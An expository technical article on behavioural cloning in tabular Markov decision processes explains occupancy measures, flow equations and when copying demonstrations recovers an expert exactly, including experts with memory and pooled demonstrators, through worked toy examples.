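# Behavioural cloning without function approximation: when copying demonstrations recovers the expert exactly, and when it does not

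## Demonstrations, policies and occupancy measures

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns to act from examples. Someone who already does the task (the expert) performs it several times, each situation and the expert's action in it are recorded, and a learner turns the recording into a rule for acting. The learner sees no score, whereas in reinforcement learning a program tries out actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. Not needing a score is the main attraction of imitation, since showing a robot how to grasp a cup is often easier than writing a formula that grades grasps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight, game playing and text generation by language models among the applications.

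Behavioural cloning is the simplest method of this family. It uses the recording to fit a rule that predicts the expert's action from the situation. The method goes back to the late 1980s, when Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained a small neural network to turn road images into steering directions, using 1,200 simulated images labelled with the correct curve. Two years later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) described a network that could take over a converted van after training on less than five minutes of human driving.

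### A Markov decision process

Nearly all the theory describes the learner's world as a Markov decision process. An office plant that a colleague looks after from Monday to Friday can illustrate the parts of this process.

Each morning the plant is in one of three states: the soil is moist, the soil is dry, or the plant has wilted. The colleague has two actions, water and wait. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that tomorrow's state is s′ if today's state is s and she takes action a. If she waters moist or dry soil, it is moist the next morning. If she waits on moist soil, it is equally likely to be moist or dry the next morning. If she waits on dry soil, the plant wilts, and a wilted plant stays wilted for the rest of the week. Under the starting distribution ρ, the soil on Monday morning is moist with probability 0.8 and dry with probability 0.2. The reward r(s, a) is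 0 on a day when the plant has wilted. On any other day it is 1 if she waits and 0.9 if she waters. The horizon H, the number of steps in an episode, is 5.

The notation P(s′ | s, a) relies on the Markov assumption that the probabilities for tomorrow's state depend only on today's state and action. The three states above would violate this assumption if soil dried faster after two days without water than after one. Adding "days since the last watering" to the state would fix the problem.

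For tasks with no natural end, theorists replace the horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the weights of all steps, starting with the current one, add up to 10, so the discount acts like a soft horizon of about 10 steps.

A trajectory is the record of one episode, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H. For example, one week might be recorded as (moist, wait), (dry, water), (moist, wait), (moist, water), (moist, wait). Demonstrations are a set of trajectories with no rewards recorded.

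### Policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). It is deterministic if one action in each state has probability 1, and random (or stochastic) otherwise. The colleague's policy is random because she tosses a coin when the soil is moist, although she always waters dry soil.

A policy may also depend on the step. If the colleague always watered on Fridays because the weekend was coming, the rule would need an index for the day, π_h(a | s), and its table would need 15 rows, one for each state on each day. A stationary policy, which ignores the day, needs only three. Both are Markov policies, since neither depends on what happened earlier in the week. A three-row table fitted to a colleague with this Friday habit would average the Friday watering into her behaviour on every other day. If she had no such habit, fitting 15 rows instead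 of three would leave the learner with a fifth as much data per row, on average.

Nothing so far requires the colleague to be good at her job. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy, which need not be optimal. The colleague's policy isn't optimal, because she spends effort watering moist soil and could avoid most of it.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the number of times that one episode contains each pair of state and action, on average:

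d(s, a) = P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … + P(s_H = s, a_H = a)

On Monday, the colleague has a 0.4 chance of "moist, wait", a 0.4 chance of "moist, water" and a 0.2 chance of "dry, water". Tuesday's soil is moist if she watered moist soil (0.4), if she left moist soil alone and it stayed moist (0.2), or if she watered dry soil (0.2). These add up to 0.8, the same as on Monday, so the chances are the same every day of the week. Summed over five days, they give occupancies of 2, 2 and 1. Every other pair has occupancy zero, because the plant never wilts under her care.

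With discounting, the formula weights each step. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write it as

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

where the sum runs over all steps from t = 0. Some papers rescale the numbers so that they add up to 1 and can pass for probabilities; *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) keeps both versions side by side. The two differ only by a constant (H in the plant example, 1/(1 − γ) with discounting), but it is an easy constant to lose when comparing results.

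The reason to care about occupancy is its link to reward. On any single step, the expected reward is the sum over all pairs of P(s_h = s, a_h = a) · r(s, a). Adding up the steps and collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives the expected total reward of the policy, J(π):

J(π) = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

For the colleague this is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.9 = 4.7. A direct count agrees: five days with a healthy plant, less three waterings at 0.1 each. (If she never watered moist soil she would average about 4.84.)

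In the formula, d depends on the policy and the world but not on the reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected reward under any reward function, so a learner that never sees the reward may still do as well as the expert. The formula also suggests imitating the expert by matching its occupancy measure directly, which is the basis of Ho and Ermon's method.

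The policy can also be recovered from its occupancy: dividing d(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s gives π(a | s). In this example, the probability of waiting on moist soil is 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. With discounting, stationary policies that share the same occupancy can differ only in states they never visit.

### Cloning by counting

Suppose an onlooker keeps a notebook for 20 weeks, or 100 days. Tabular behavioural cloning turns the notebook into a policy by the most obvious route:

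π̂(a | s) = (times the expert took a in s) ÷ (visits to s)

| State and action | Expected visits per week | Count in 20 weeks | Cloned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| moist, wait | 2 | 44 | 0.55 |
| moist, water | 2 | 36 | 0.45 |
| dry, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dry, water | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| wilted, either action | 0 | 0 | undefined (0 ÷ 0) |

Any probabilities in the last row would fit the notebook equally well, so the row needs a convention. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives every action equal probability in a state without visits, so each of the two actions has probability 1/2 when the plant is wilted.

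Dividing the counts by 20 gives estimated occupancies of 2.2, 1.8 and 1. So cloning uses the ratio formula above with counts in place of true occupancies, but it copies only the ratio. If the cloned policy took over the plant, its own occupancies would be about 2.16, 1.77 and 1.07, which match neither the notebook's estimates nor the colleague's true occupancies exactly. Xu and colleagues describe a policy as a conditional distribution (actions given the state) and an occupancy measure as a marginal one, and with limited data, matching the first is a different task from matching the second. The clone would earn about 4.72 a week, slightly more than the colleague, because she happens to look slightly lazier in the notebook than she is. The imitation gap, the expert's expected reward minus the learner's, is then slightly negative.

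Counting may look like a crude first attempt. It is in fact the best possible fit by the usual yardstick, the log loss, which charges the learner minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that the expert took. The argument starts from the probability of a whole trajectory:

P(trajectory) = ρ(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · P(s_H | s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) · π(a_H | s_H)

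Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum with two groups of terms:

−log P(trajectory) = −Σ log π(a_h | s_h) − [log ρ(s₁) + Σ log P(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h)]

The term in brackets describes how soil dries. Given the state and the action, soil dries in the same way whichever policy chose the action, so this term is the same for every candidate policy and only the log loss affects the comparison. Choosing the policy with the smallest log loss is therefore the same as choosing the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable (maximum likelihood), and the learner can do it without knowing the transition probabilities.

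In a table, the remaining sum also splits into a separate term for each state. For moist soil, with p as the probability of waiting, the loss is −44 log p − 36 log(1 − p). Its slope is zero where 44/p = 36/(1 − p), so p = 44/80 = 0.55, the observed frequency of waiting. The loss there is 55.05 (in natural logarithms), compared with 67.76 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.5, the colleague's true policy, it is 55.45, so the table fits her record slightly better than her true policy does. This is because the table has fitted chance variation in those 80 days as well as her habits. Chance variation is proportionally smaller in longer records.

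### Tables and function approximation

A tabular representation, as Murphy (2025) calls it in *Reinforcement Learning*, has one freely chosen entry for each state and action, so nothing learned about moist soil affects the row for dry soil. This independence simplifies the theory, but it also makes tables fail when there are many states. A black-and-white image of 30 by 32 pixels, the size of the camera input to Pomerleau's network, has about 10²⁸⁹ possible values. Hardly any image would appear twice, so a few rows of the table would have one visit each and the rest would have none.

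Function approximation replaces the table with a family of policies π_θ, defined by a limited set of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The criterion can stay the same because the transition terms still drop out of the likelihood. But the loss no longer splits by state, since adjusting θ to suit one state shifts the action probabilities in others. This sharing lets the learner make an informed guess in states missing from the demonstrations. However, the family may contain no policy that behaves like the expert. For example, a learner might have only one adjustable number, the probability of watering in any condition. The notebook has 56 waterings in 100 days, so minimizing the log loss sets this probability to 0.56. The learner then leaves dry soil dry 44% of the time and kills the plant. Theorists call the expert realizable when the family contains its policy.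 A full table makes every Markov expert realizable, but it needs separate rows for each step if the expert's policy changes with the step.

### Three meanings of "recovering the expert"

"Cloning recovers the expert" can mean that the copy has the same policy, produces the same distribution over trajectories, or earns the same expected reward.

Two policies are strictly the same only if they give the same action probabilities in every state, including states the expert never enters. Suppose the notebook has grown so long that the moist row has converged to one half. The copy now agrees with the colleague on moist and dry soil. For a wilted plant, however, the copy chooses by coin toss, whereas she would always water. The policies still differ, and more weeks of records would not change this because the plant never wilts under her care.

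Yet the two have the same distribution over trajectories, because every possible week has the same probability under both and none of those weeks contains a wilted plant. Log-loss cloning aims to match this distribution. Foster and colleagues describe it as maximum-likelihood estimation of the expert's trajectory distribution, whether the policies come from a table or a neural network, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation. The agreement holds under the conditions in which the demonstrations were recorded, but if the plant wilts over a holiday before the copy takes over, the coin toss begins to matter.

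Matching the colleague's expected reward is a much weaker requirement than matching the colleague's occupancy measure. A helper who waters every day never lets the plant wilt. If the reward counted only days with a healthy plant, the helper would score 5, the same as the colleague, who waits twice a week on average. With the penalty for watering included, the helper scores 4.5 and the colleague 4.7. Equal scores under one reward therefore don't guarantee equal scores under another, and the imitator usually doesn't know which reward applies. For this reason, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, write the standard goal as a small gap in expected reward under the reward that makes the gap largest. Meeting that goal amounts to matching the occupancy measure.

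Matching occupancy is still weaker than matching trajectories. As Lazzati and Metelli point out, it fixes the average total reward but not the spread around that average, which a careful expert in finance or driving may be managing. When occupancies are kept separately for each step, the copy can match the expert's occupancies without matching its trajectories only if the actions of one or both depend on earlier steps as well as the current state.

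Conversely, two policies with the same trajectory distribution have the same expected reward, and a small difference between the distributions changes it only slightly. If the total reward always lies between 0 and R, and the probability of every event differs by at most ε between the two distributions, then the expected rewards differ by at most R·ε. In the plant example, R = 5, so if the probability of any event in the week differs by at most one percentage point between the copy and the colleague, the copy loses at most 0.05 in expected reward per week.

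## A small, fully recorded world with unlimited demonstrations

The plant notebook covered only 100 days, so its counts reflected both the colleague's habits and chance. Unlimited demonstrations remove the effect of chance, and a world with three states is small enough to show exactly what remains.

The states are rooms A, B and C, and every episode starts in A. In A, "stay" returns to A and "go" leads to B. In B, "back" leads to A and "leap" leads to C. In C, "wait" returns to C and "climb" leads to A. In A, the expert chooses "go" with probability 2/3 and "stay" with probability 1/3. In B, it always chooses "back", so it never enters C. If placed in C, it would always choose "climb", but no recording shows this. Episodes have no fixed end, and the discount factor γ is 1/2.

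Write d(A) and d(B) for the expert's discounted visits to A and B. They satisfy two equations:

d(A) = 1 + ½ · [⅓ · d(A) + d(B)]

d(B) = ½ · ⅔ · d(A)

The 1 stands for the start of the episode. Every later visit to A follows either a "stay" in A or a "back" in B. The factor ½ appears because each visit counts half as much as one a step earlier. The second equation gives d(B) = d(A)/3, and substituting this into the first gives d(A) = 1.5 and d(B) = 0.5. Multiplying by the expert's action probabilities then gives the occupancy measure, and dividing undoes the multiplication:

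| State and action | Occupancy | Divided by the state's total |
|---|---|---|
| A, go | 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.5 = 2/3 |
| A, stay | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3 |
| B, back | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 |
| B, leap | 0 | 0 / 0.5 = 0 |
| C, wait | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| C, climb | 0 | 0 / 0 |

The zeros in the table have different meanings. The expert was in B an unlimited number of times and never leapt, so the copy correctly gives "leap" probability 0 there. The expert was never in C, so no number of recordings can show how often it would wait or climb there.

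### The flow equations

The two equations for d(A) and d(B) used the expert's policy. A more general version leaves the policy out:

Σₐ d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ · Σ d(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′), for every state s, with every d(s, a) ≥ 0

where the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. These are the flow equations, also known as the Bellman flow constraints. The left side is the discounted number of visits to s, and the right side is the discounted number of arrivals there, including the start.

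For room B the equation is d(B, back) + d(B, leap) = ½ · d(A, go), and the expert's numbers satisfy it, since 0.5 = ½ · 1.0. Swapping the two numbers for A, so that "go" has 0.5 and "stay" has 1.0, keeps the total at 2. But B then has 0.5 visits and only 0.25 arrivals, which no policy can produce.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that if the numbers d(s, a) satisfy the flow equations, they are the occupancy measure of the policy π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ d(s, a). The occupancy measure of any stationary Markov policy also satisfies the flow equations, and applying the same formula to it returns the policy. The three researchers wanted this result because the flow equations are linear in d, so standard linear-programming software can search through occupancy measures for the best one, which the formula then converts into a policy.

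Ho and Ermon restate the theorem as saying that only one policy has a given occupancy measure. This is true only if that policy visits every state, because the division is undefined in states it never visits. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) state the exception explicitly in *Matching Multiple Experts*, where they note that two policies with the same occupancy measure visit the same states and agree in all of them, but may differ elsewhere.

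The proof has three steps.

**Every occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations.** The chance of starting in s is ρ(s). The chance of being in s at step t + 1 is the sum, over all pairs (s′, a′), of the chance of that pair at step t times P(s | s′, a′). Multiplying both sides of this second equality by γᵗ⁺¹, summing over all t, and adding ρ(s) to both sides gives the flow equation for s.

**Every solution is the occupancy measure of its own ratio policy.** Let d be a solution and π its ratio policy, with any action probabilities at all in states where d is zero. Then d(s, a) equals π(a | s) times the state's total everywhere, because in the zero states both sides are 0. Replacing the state's total by the right side of the flow equation gives

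d(s, a) = π(a | s) · [ρ(s) + γ · Σ d(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)]

The true occupancy measure of π satisfies the same equation, by the previous step. Let e(s, a) be the difference between d and this true measure. Subtracting one equation from the other removes ρ(s):

e(s, a) = γ · π(a | s) · Σ e(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

Take absolute values and add up over all s and a. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, and so do the transition probabilities out of each pair, which leaves

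Σ |e(s, a)| ≤ γ · Σ |e(s′, a′)|

The two sums are equal. If γ is less than 1, a nonnegative number that is at most γ times itself must be 0. So d is the occupancy measure of π. Syed and colleagues state this step as a property of a matrix, but they also rely on γ being less than 1.

**Two stationary Markov policies with the same occupancy measure d are identical on visited states.** For each policy, d(s, a) is the total occupancy of s times π(a | s). Wherever that total is above zero, dividing by it gives the same π(a | s) for both.

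The middle step of the argument fails as written for fixed-length episodes without a discount, because γ = 1 makes the inequality trivial. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate set of equations for each step of the episode. Visits at step 1 must match the starting distribution, and visits at each later step must match arrivals from the step before. Uniqueness then follows by working forward from step 1, using a policy table with a separate row for each state at each step.

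The theorem means that a clone that copies the ratios also copies the whole measure. The clone in the three-room world, run on its own, has occupancies of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The clone of the plant notebook fell slightly short of an exact copy because, by chance, visits and arrivals in the notebook did not balance.

### Why whole trajectories match

An occupancy measure doesn't record the order of events, so equal occupancies alone don't guarantee that the copy's episodes match the expert's. The proof that they do starts from the previous section's product formula for a trajectory's probability. The formula's environment terms (the starting and transition probabilities) are the same for the expert and the copy, so only the policy terms could differ.

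Suppose first that the expert visits every state in the trajectory. The copy has the expert's action probabilities in all of those states, so the policy terms in the product are the same for both, and the trajectory is equally likely under either policy. For example, the trajectory "A, go, B, back, A, stay" has probability 2/3 · 1 · 1/3 = 2/9 under both.

If the trajectory contains a state that the expert never visits, the trajectory has probability 0 under both the expert and the copy. The part that ends on entering the first such state includes only actions taken in visited states, where the copy acts as the expert does. This part therefore has the same probability under both, and that probability is 0 because the expert never reaches the state. The full trajectory can't be more likely than its beginning, so its probability under the copy is also 0.

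This is why the open row for C does no harm. The copy could enter C only by leaping from B, which it never does, so the row can contain any probabilities. In its version of the ratio formula, RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of online lecture notes, likewise uses an arbitrary action rule wherever the occupancy is zero.

The argument covers trajectories of every finite length, and the probabilities of these finite beginnings also determine the distribution over infinite trajectories. So anything computed from an episode has the same distribution under the expert and the copy. In particular, the total reward has the same average and spread, so the imitation gap is zero for every reward function.

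### The conditions for exactness

Each condition for an exact copy enters at an identifiable point of the argument.

| Condition | Where the argument uses it |
|---|---|
| The record holds everything the expert used to choose its actions | The policy terms contain only recorded states and actions |
| The expert is Markov in the recorded state, with the same rule at every step unless the state includes the step | Each action contributes one term π(a \| s), whatever happened earlier |
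| Every state has its own entry in the table | The copy can take the correct ratio in all visited states at once |
| Trajectories are unlimited and independent | Average counts converge to occupancies, and every visited state turns up |
| Visits carry the same discount as the measure, if a discounted measure is the target | The weighted counts converge to d and not to some other set of numbers |
| The start and the transition probabilities are the same when the copy is in use | The environment terms are the same for expert and copy |

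Suppose an expert goes from A only when a light is green. If nobody recorded the light, this violates the condition about the record. An expert that alternates between going and staying is not Markov, even though the recording shows everything it used. Policies with memory are common in practice. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) mentions ensembles of policies and policies that change during training.

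The argument doesn't require the expert to be good, or the learner to have a reward or know the transition probabilities, so the table leaves these conditions out. The learner could also learn the transition probabilities from the same recordings without affecting the policy, because the log-likelihood splits for a set of independent trajectories as it does for a single one, as *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows.

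The condition on discounting is the easiest to misread, because the policy does not depend on it. Suppose every recording in the three-room world stops after two actions, and the learner counts visits without any discount. The average counts are 8/9 for "go", 4/9 for "stay" and 2/3 for "back". They add up to 2, just as the discounted occupancies do, but they are different numbers. Yet "go" still has a share of (8/9) / (12/9) = 2/3 in room A. A Markov expert chooses in the same way on every visit to a state, so any weights that depend only on the step cancel when the learner divides. The weights matter to a learner that wants the occupancy measure itself, for instance as a target to match. (They also matter to the policy when the expert has memory.)

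The learner can get the weights right in two ways. It can multiply each visit at step t by γᵗ. In practice it must cut the recordings off somewhere, but this loses little. With γ = 1/2, for example, the first ten steps carry 99.9% of the total weight. Or it can end each recording at random, with probability 1 − γ after every step, and count visits without weights. A recording survives to step t with probability γᵗ, so the average counts are already discounted. Bergerault and colleagues note that imitation learning usually assumes recordings whose lengths are random in this way.

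### One visit or infinitely many

Some experts can be copied exactly without unlimited demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic, one recorded visit to a state is enough to show what it always does there. In room B, for example, the first recorded "back" sets the row to its correct value, and later recordings don't change it. If the expert also always chose "go" in A, a recording of just two actions, "go" and "back", would make the copy exact. In a larger world, the copy of a deterministic expert becomes exact once every state the expert visits has appeared in the recordings. With finitely many states and independent recordings, this happens after a finite number of recordings, although a rare state may make that number large.

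Room A is different, because the expert randomizes there. After 300 visits, the chance that exactly 200 of the recorded actions are "go" is about 5%. After 300,000 visits, the chance of exactly 200,000 is only about 0.15%, although the typical error in the estimated probability has shrunk from about 0.027 to about 0.0009. More data makes an exact match less likely even as the copy approaches the expert, so exactness holds only in the limit.

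After one recorded "go", the row for A gives "go" probability 1 whether the expert always goes or goes two times out of three, so the table can't show which case applies. Many theoretical papers assume a deterministic expert, as Xu and colleagues do, and Foster and colleagues remarked in 2024 that theorists had given cloning of random experts little attention. The assumption makes proofs easier, but it removes the estimation problem in room A and leaves only the problem of finding every state.

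The choice of imitation method matters less with unlimited demonstrations than with a small data set. Xu and colleagues observe that matching the expert's policy and matching its occupancy measure can both recover the expert's policy when the number of expert trajectories is infinite.

### One endless recording

An infinite amount of data isn't always enough, because it also matters how the data arise, for example whether they come from infinitely many separate recordings or from one that never ends.

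In the three-room world this works for the policy. The expert returns to A and B forever, so both rows receive unlimited visits. In the long run, 40% of the recorded steps are "A, go", 20% are "A, stay" and 40% are "B, back". Dividing 0.4 by 0.6 gives 2/3 again. But these frequencies differ from the discounted occupancies, which are 50%, 25% and 25% of their total. Weighting the recording by the discount doesn't fix this, because the first step would then carry half the weight. The result would depend mostly on the first few steps, and a longer recording would not average out their randomness.

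We now add an entrance hall where every episode begins. There the expert tosses a fair coin to choose between a left and a right door, both of which lead to A, and never returns to the hall. The endless recording therefore contains only one action taken in the hall. If the expert went left, the table gives "left" probability 1 forever. That one visit would have been enough if the expert were deterministic. If the right door led instead to another group of rooms with no way back, this recording would contain none of them, even though the expert visits them in half of all episodes.

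In general, a Markov policy in a fixed world produces a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In a finite world, an endless run of the chain eventually settles into a group of states that it visits again and again, so one endless recording recovers a random expert's policy only in that group. Separate recordings each begin at the start, so they keep sampling the hall and both doors.

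### Starting somewhere else

The copy matches the three-room expert exactly in episodes that start in A. In an episode that starts in C, the copy has to use the row that the recordings did not fill in.

Suppose each step spent in A earns a reward of 1. Starting from C, the expert climbs out immediately and earns a discounted reward of 0.75. A copy that follows the convention of equal probabilities waits half the time and earns 0.5. A copy whose open row is set to "always wait" stays in C and earns nothing. All three policies behave identically from A, so they fit the unlimited recordings equally well. More recordings from A would not help the learner choose between them, but a single recording that starts in C would, because the expert is deterministic there.

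The copy can still behave exactly like the expert when the episode begins in a new state. If it begins in B, for example, the copy has the right row for B and for every state that can follow. The start therefore doesn't have to stay the same, as long as the new one cannot lead to a state missing from the recordings.

Much the same applies to changes in the transition probabilities. Suppose the door from A to B jams half the time, so that "go" often leaves the walker in A. The occupancies change to about 1.14 for "go", 0.57 for "stay" and 0.29 for "back". The expert and the copy both have these new occupancies, because both still choose "go" with probability 2/3. A learner that had stored the old occupancies as its target could not match them with any policy in the new world. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2019) accordingly states the correspondence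 between policies and occupancy measures with the start and the transition probabilities held fixed.

If the change makes C reachable, the copy is no longer exact. For example, if "back" slips into C one time in ten, the expert makes about 1.481 discounted visits to A when starting from A, compared with 1.475 for the copy that tosses a coin in C. The difference is small because slips are rare and discounting reduces the weight of later visits. It could be much larger if the discount factor were near 1 or C were harder to leave.

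These calculations assume that the expert would keep its old policy in the changed world. A person who noticed the door was jamming might stop trying it. The copy has learned only what the expert did while the door worked, so it would still choose "go" two times out of three.

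## Experts whose choices depend on the past, and pooled demonstrations

The copy of the three-room expert was exact because that expert chose in the same way on every visit to a room. An expert with memory may choose differently from one visit to the next. For example, a world might have one state and two actions: "loop", which returns to the state, and "leave", which ends the episode. If the expert loops exactly twice and then leaves, its choice depends on how many loops it has already made, and the state doesn't include that number.

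Without discounting, the expert's occupancies are 2 for "loop" and 1 for "leave", so the cloned table gives "loop" probability 2/3. The clone uses this probability on every visit, and therefore makes exactly k loops with probability (2/3)ᵏ · 1/3:

| Loops in the episode | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/27 | 8/81 | 16/81 |

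The clone still averages two loops, but it makes exactly two with probability only 4/27 and leaves at once with probability 1/3. The variance of the number of loops is 0 for the expert and 6 for the clone. More data would not help, because all the recordings are identical and the table reaches its final values after one recording.

### Why the averages agree

The main theorem of *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) states that for any policy, with or without memory, there is a Markov policy with the same occupancy measure, provided that measure is sigma-finite. This means that the state-action pairs can be divided into countably many groups, each with a finite expected number of visits. With finitely many states and actions, the condition only requires that no pair has infinitely many expected visits, which a fixed horizon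 or a discount factor below 1 guarantees. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes note that textbooks had reported the finite case for decades, and that their contribution is the extension to continuous states and actions.

For a finite world with discounting, most of the proof follows from the flow equations, which depend only on how often the expert takes each action in each state, not on how it chose the action. The occupancy measure of an expert with memory therefore satisfies them too, so it is also the occupancy measure of the expert's ratio policy. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compared only stationary Markov policies.

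The theorem can fail when expected visits are infinite. Suppose the expert tosses a coin at the start and either leaves at once or loops forever. Without discounting, "loop" has infinite occupancy and "leave" has occupancy 1/2. No Markov policy can match this, because a policy that gives "leave" any positive probability eventually leaves, so its occupancy for "leave" is 1, and any other policy never leaves, so its occupancy is 0.

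Policies with equal occupancies have equal expected reward for every reward function of state and action. But two details matter here that did not matter for a Markov expert.

The discount affects which Markov policy matches the expert. With γ = 1/2, the two-loop expert has discounted occupancies of 1.5 and 0.25, and the matching Markov policy loops with probability 6/7. That policy averages six loops per episode, compared with the expert's two. To match the expert's discounted reward, a learner must therefore weight its counts by the discount.

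RL Theory stresses that the matching Markov policy also depends on the starting distribution. Suppose a walker enters a hall by the north or south door, equally often, and always leaves by the opposite one. If the state inside is just "hall", the clone leaves by each door with probability 1/2. If every episode now starts at the north door, the walker always leaves by the south door but the clone does so only half the time, even though the recordings cover every state.

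### Two drivers in one data set

Pooling demonstrations can create the same problem even when no individual expert has memory. Suppose a route has two junctions, and the streets rejoin in between, so that either turn at the first leads to the second. One driver always turns left and another always turns right, so each follows a Markov policy. With equal numbers of trips from both, the table gives "left" probability 1/2 at each junction, and in half its trips the clone turns left at one junction and right at the other, which neither driver ever does.

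The pool is equivalent to the policy of a single driver who tosses a coin before setting off, remembers the result and sticks to it. The theorem therefore applies, and the clone matches the pool's average number of left turns at each junction.

Mixing the turns can affect only measures of whole trajectories, provided that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a left turn followed by a right turn led into a flooded street, while two right turns did not. What happens after a right turn at the second junction would then depend on the first turn, so "second junction" would not satisfy the Markov assumption. The state would have to record the first turn. The table would then have separate rows for "second junction after a left" and "second junction after a right", and the clone would stop mixing the turns. A fine for mixing turns would also require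 the state to record the first turn, because the reward may depend only on the current state and action.

Variance is one such measure. If each left turn adds ten minutes, the pooled drivers lose either 0 or 20 minutes, with a variance of 100. The clone loses 0, 10 or 20 minutes, with a variance of 50. Both lose 10 minutes on average, but the chance of losing more than 15 is 1/4 for the clone and 1/2 for the drivers. Cloning reduces the variance here but increased it for the two-loop expert, so a clone can be more or less risky than the experts it copies. Other such measures include whether a driver follows a rule like "never turn both ways in one trip" and how evenly a single episode spreads its visits over the states. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) argues that memory is essential for exploring well within a limited number of episodes, even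 though Markov policies are sufficient when only expected visits count.

In each state, the clone weights the pooled experts by how often they visited it, which may differ from their share of the recordings. If half the recordings come from an expert who leaves the one-state world at once and half from one who loops four times first, the second expert supplies five of every six entries. The recordings again average two loops and one exit, so the table is identical to the one for the two-loop expert.

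Whole trajectories do contain the missing information. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) uses them to separate experts whose recordings are unlabelled. The method finds states where the recordings contain more than one action, then links actions that occur in the same trajectory. In the driving example, it would link "left at the first junction" to "left at the second". With three or more experts, its guarantee requires that if any two disagree in a state, all of them take different actions there. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) proves, for its class of mixed demonstrators, that the distribution of unlabelled trajectories of some finite length determines the components of the mixture, apart from their names.

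All of this assumes that the pooled experts act in the same world. Suppose half the recordings come from dry roads, where one expert drives fast, and half from icy roads, where another drives slowly. If the recordings omit the road condition, the clone drives fast half the time on ice. If driving fast on ice always ends in a ditch, the clone ends up there in a quarter of all trips, while the experts never do, so even its expected reward differs from theirs.

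Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, warn that matching occupancies averaged over several environments may not recover a policy, because the averaged flow equation imposes too few constraints. That argument seems too broad, since each environment also has its own flow equations. If one policy produced all the data, dividing the averaged state-action occupancy by the averaged state occupancy still recovers that policy in visited states. The road example is difficult because two experts produced the data, and no single policy that ignores the road condition has their combined occupancy measure.

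### Adding the past to the state

The obvious fix is to add whatever the expert remembers to the state. For the two-loop expert, the time step is enough, because the expert loops at steps 1 and 2 and leaves at step 3. A table with a row for each step copies it exactly after one recording. The time step matters even more when episodes have a fixed limit. With a limit of three actions, the clone without the time step has still not left in 8 of 27 episodes and averages about 1.41 loops instead of two, so it no longer matches even the expert's occupancy measure. The equivalence theorem for fixed-length episodes needs a Markov policy that may change with the time step.

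Adding the time step to the state does not help with the two drivers, because the first junction always comes at step 1 and the second at step 2. The state needs to include the first turn instead. When nobody knows what the expert remembers, the safe choice is to include the whole history, but the table then grows very quickly. The plant has three states, two actions and five steps, so a table indexed by state and step has 15 rows. A table indexed by full history has up to 4,665 rows, of which 3,888 are for the last step. Twenty recorded weeks could fill at most 20 of those last-step rows.

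Human demonstrators' choices do seem to depend on the past. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained neural networks on human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. On held-out demonstrations, the networks predicted actions more accurately from the camera image 10 steps earlier than from the current image, and the same was true for every delay shorter than 18 steps. For a Markov demonstrator, the current observation would be at least as informative as an older one. Part of the effect may come from things the demonstrators saw but the images left out, which can look like memory in the data.

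Robots do not need to store a separate row for each history. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to compress everything the robot has observed into a running summary, which the network updates at every step. One of the paper's examples is a robot that picks up a cup, inspects it and puts it back. The scene looks almost the same before and after, but the right next action is different.

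On a benchmark of memory-dependent tasks, Chronos succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, against 11.2% for π0.5, a larger model whose only input is the current observation. The two systems differ in more than memory, so the whole gap can't be attributed to memory. But Mem-0, which also has memory, reached 50.8%, so memory probably accounts for much of the difference.

### How many demonstrations memory can require

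A running summary helps if the expert's memory has a simple structure. Lazzati and Metelli proved that without such structure, the number of demonstrations needed to match trajectories can grow exponentially with the horizon.

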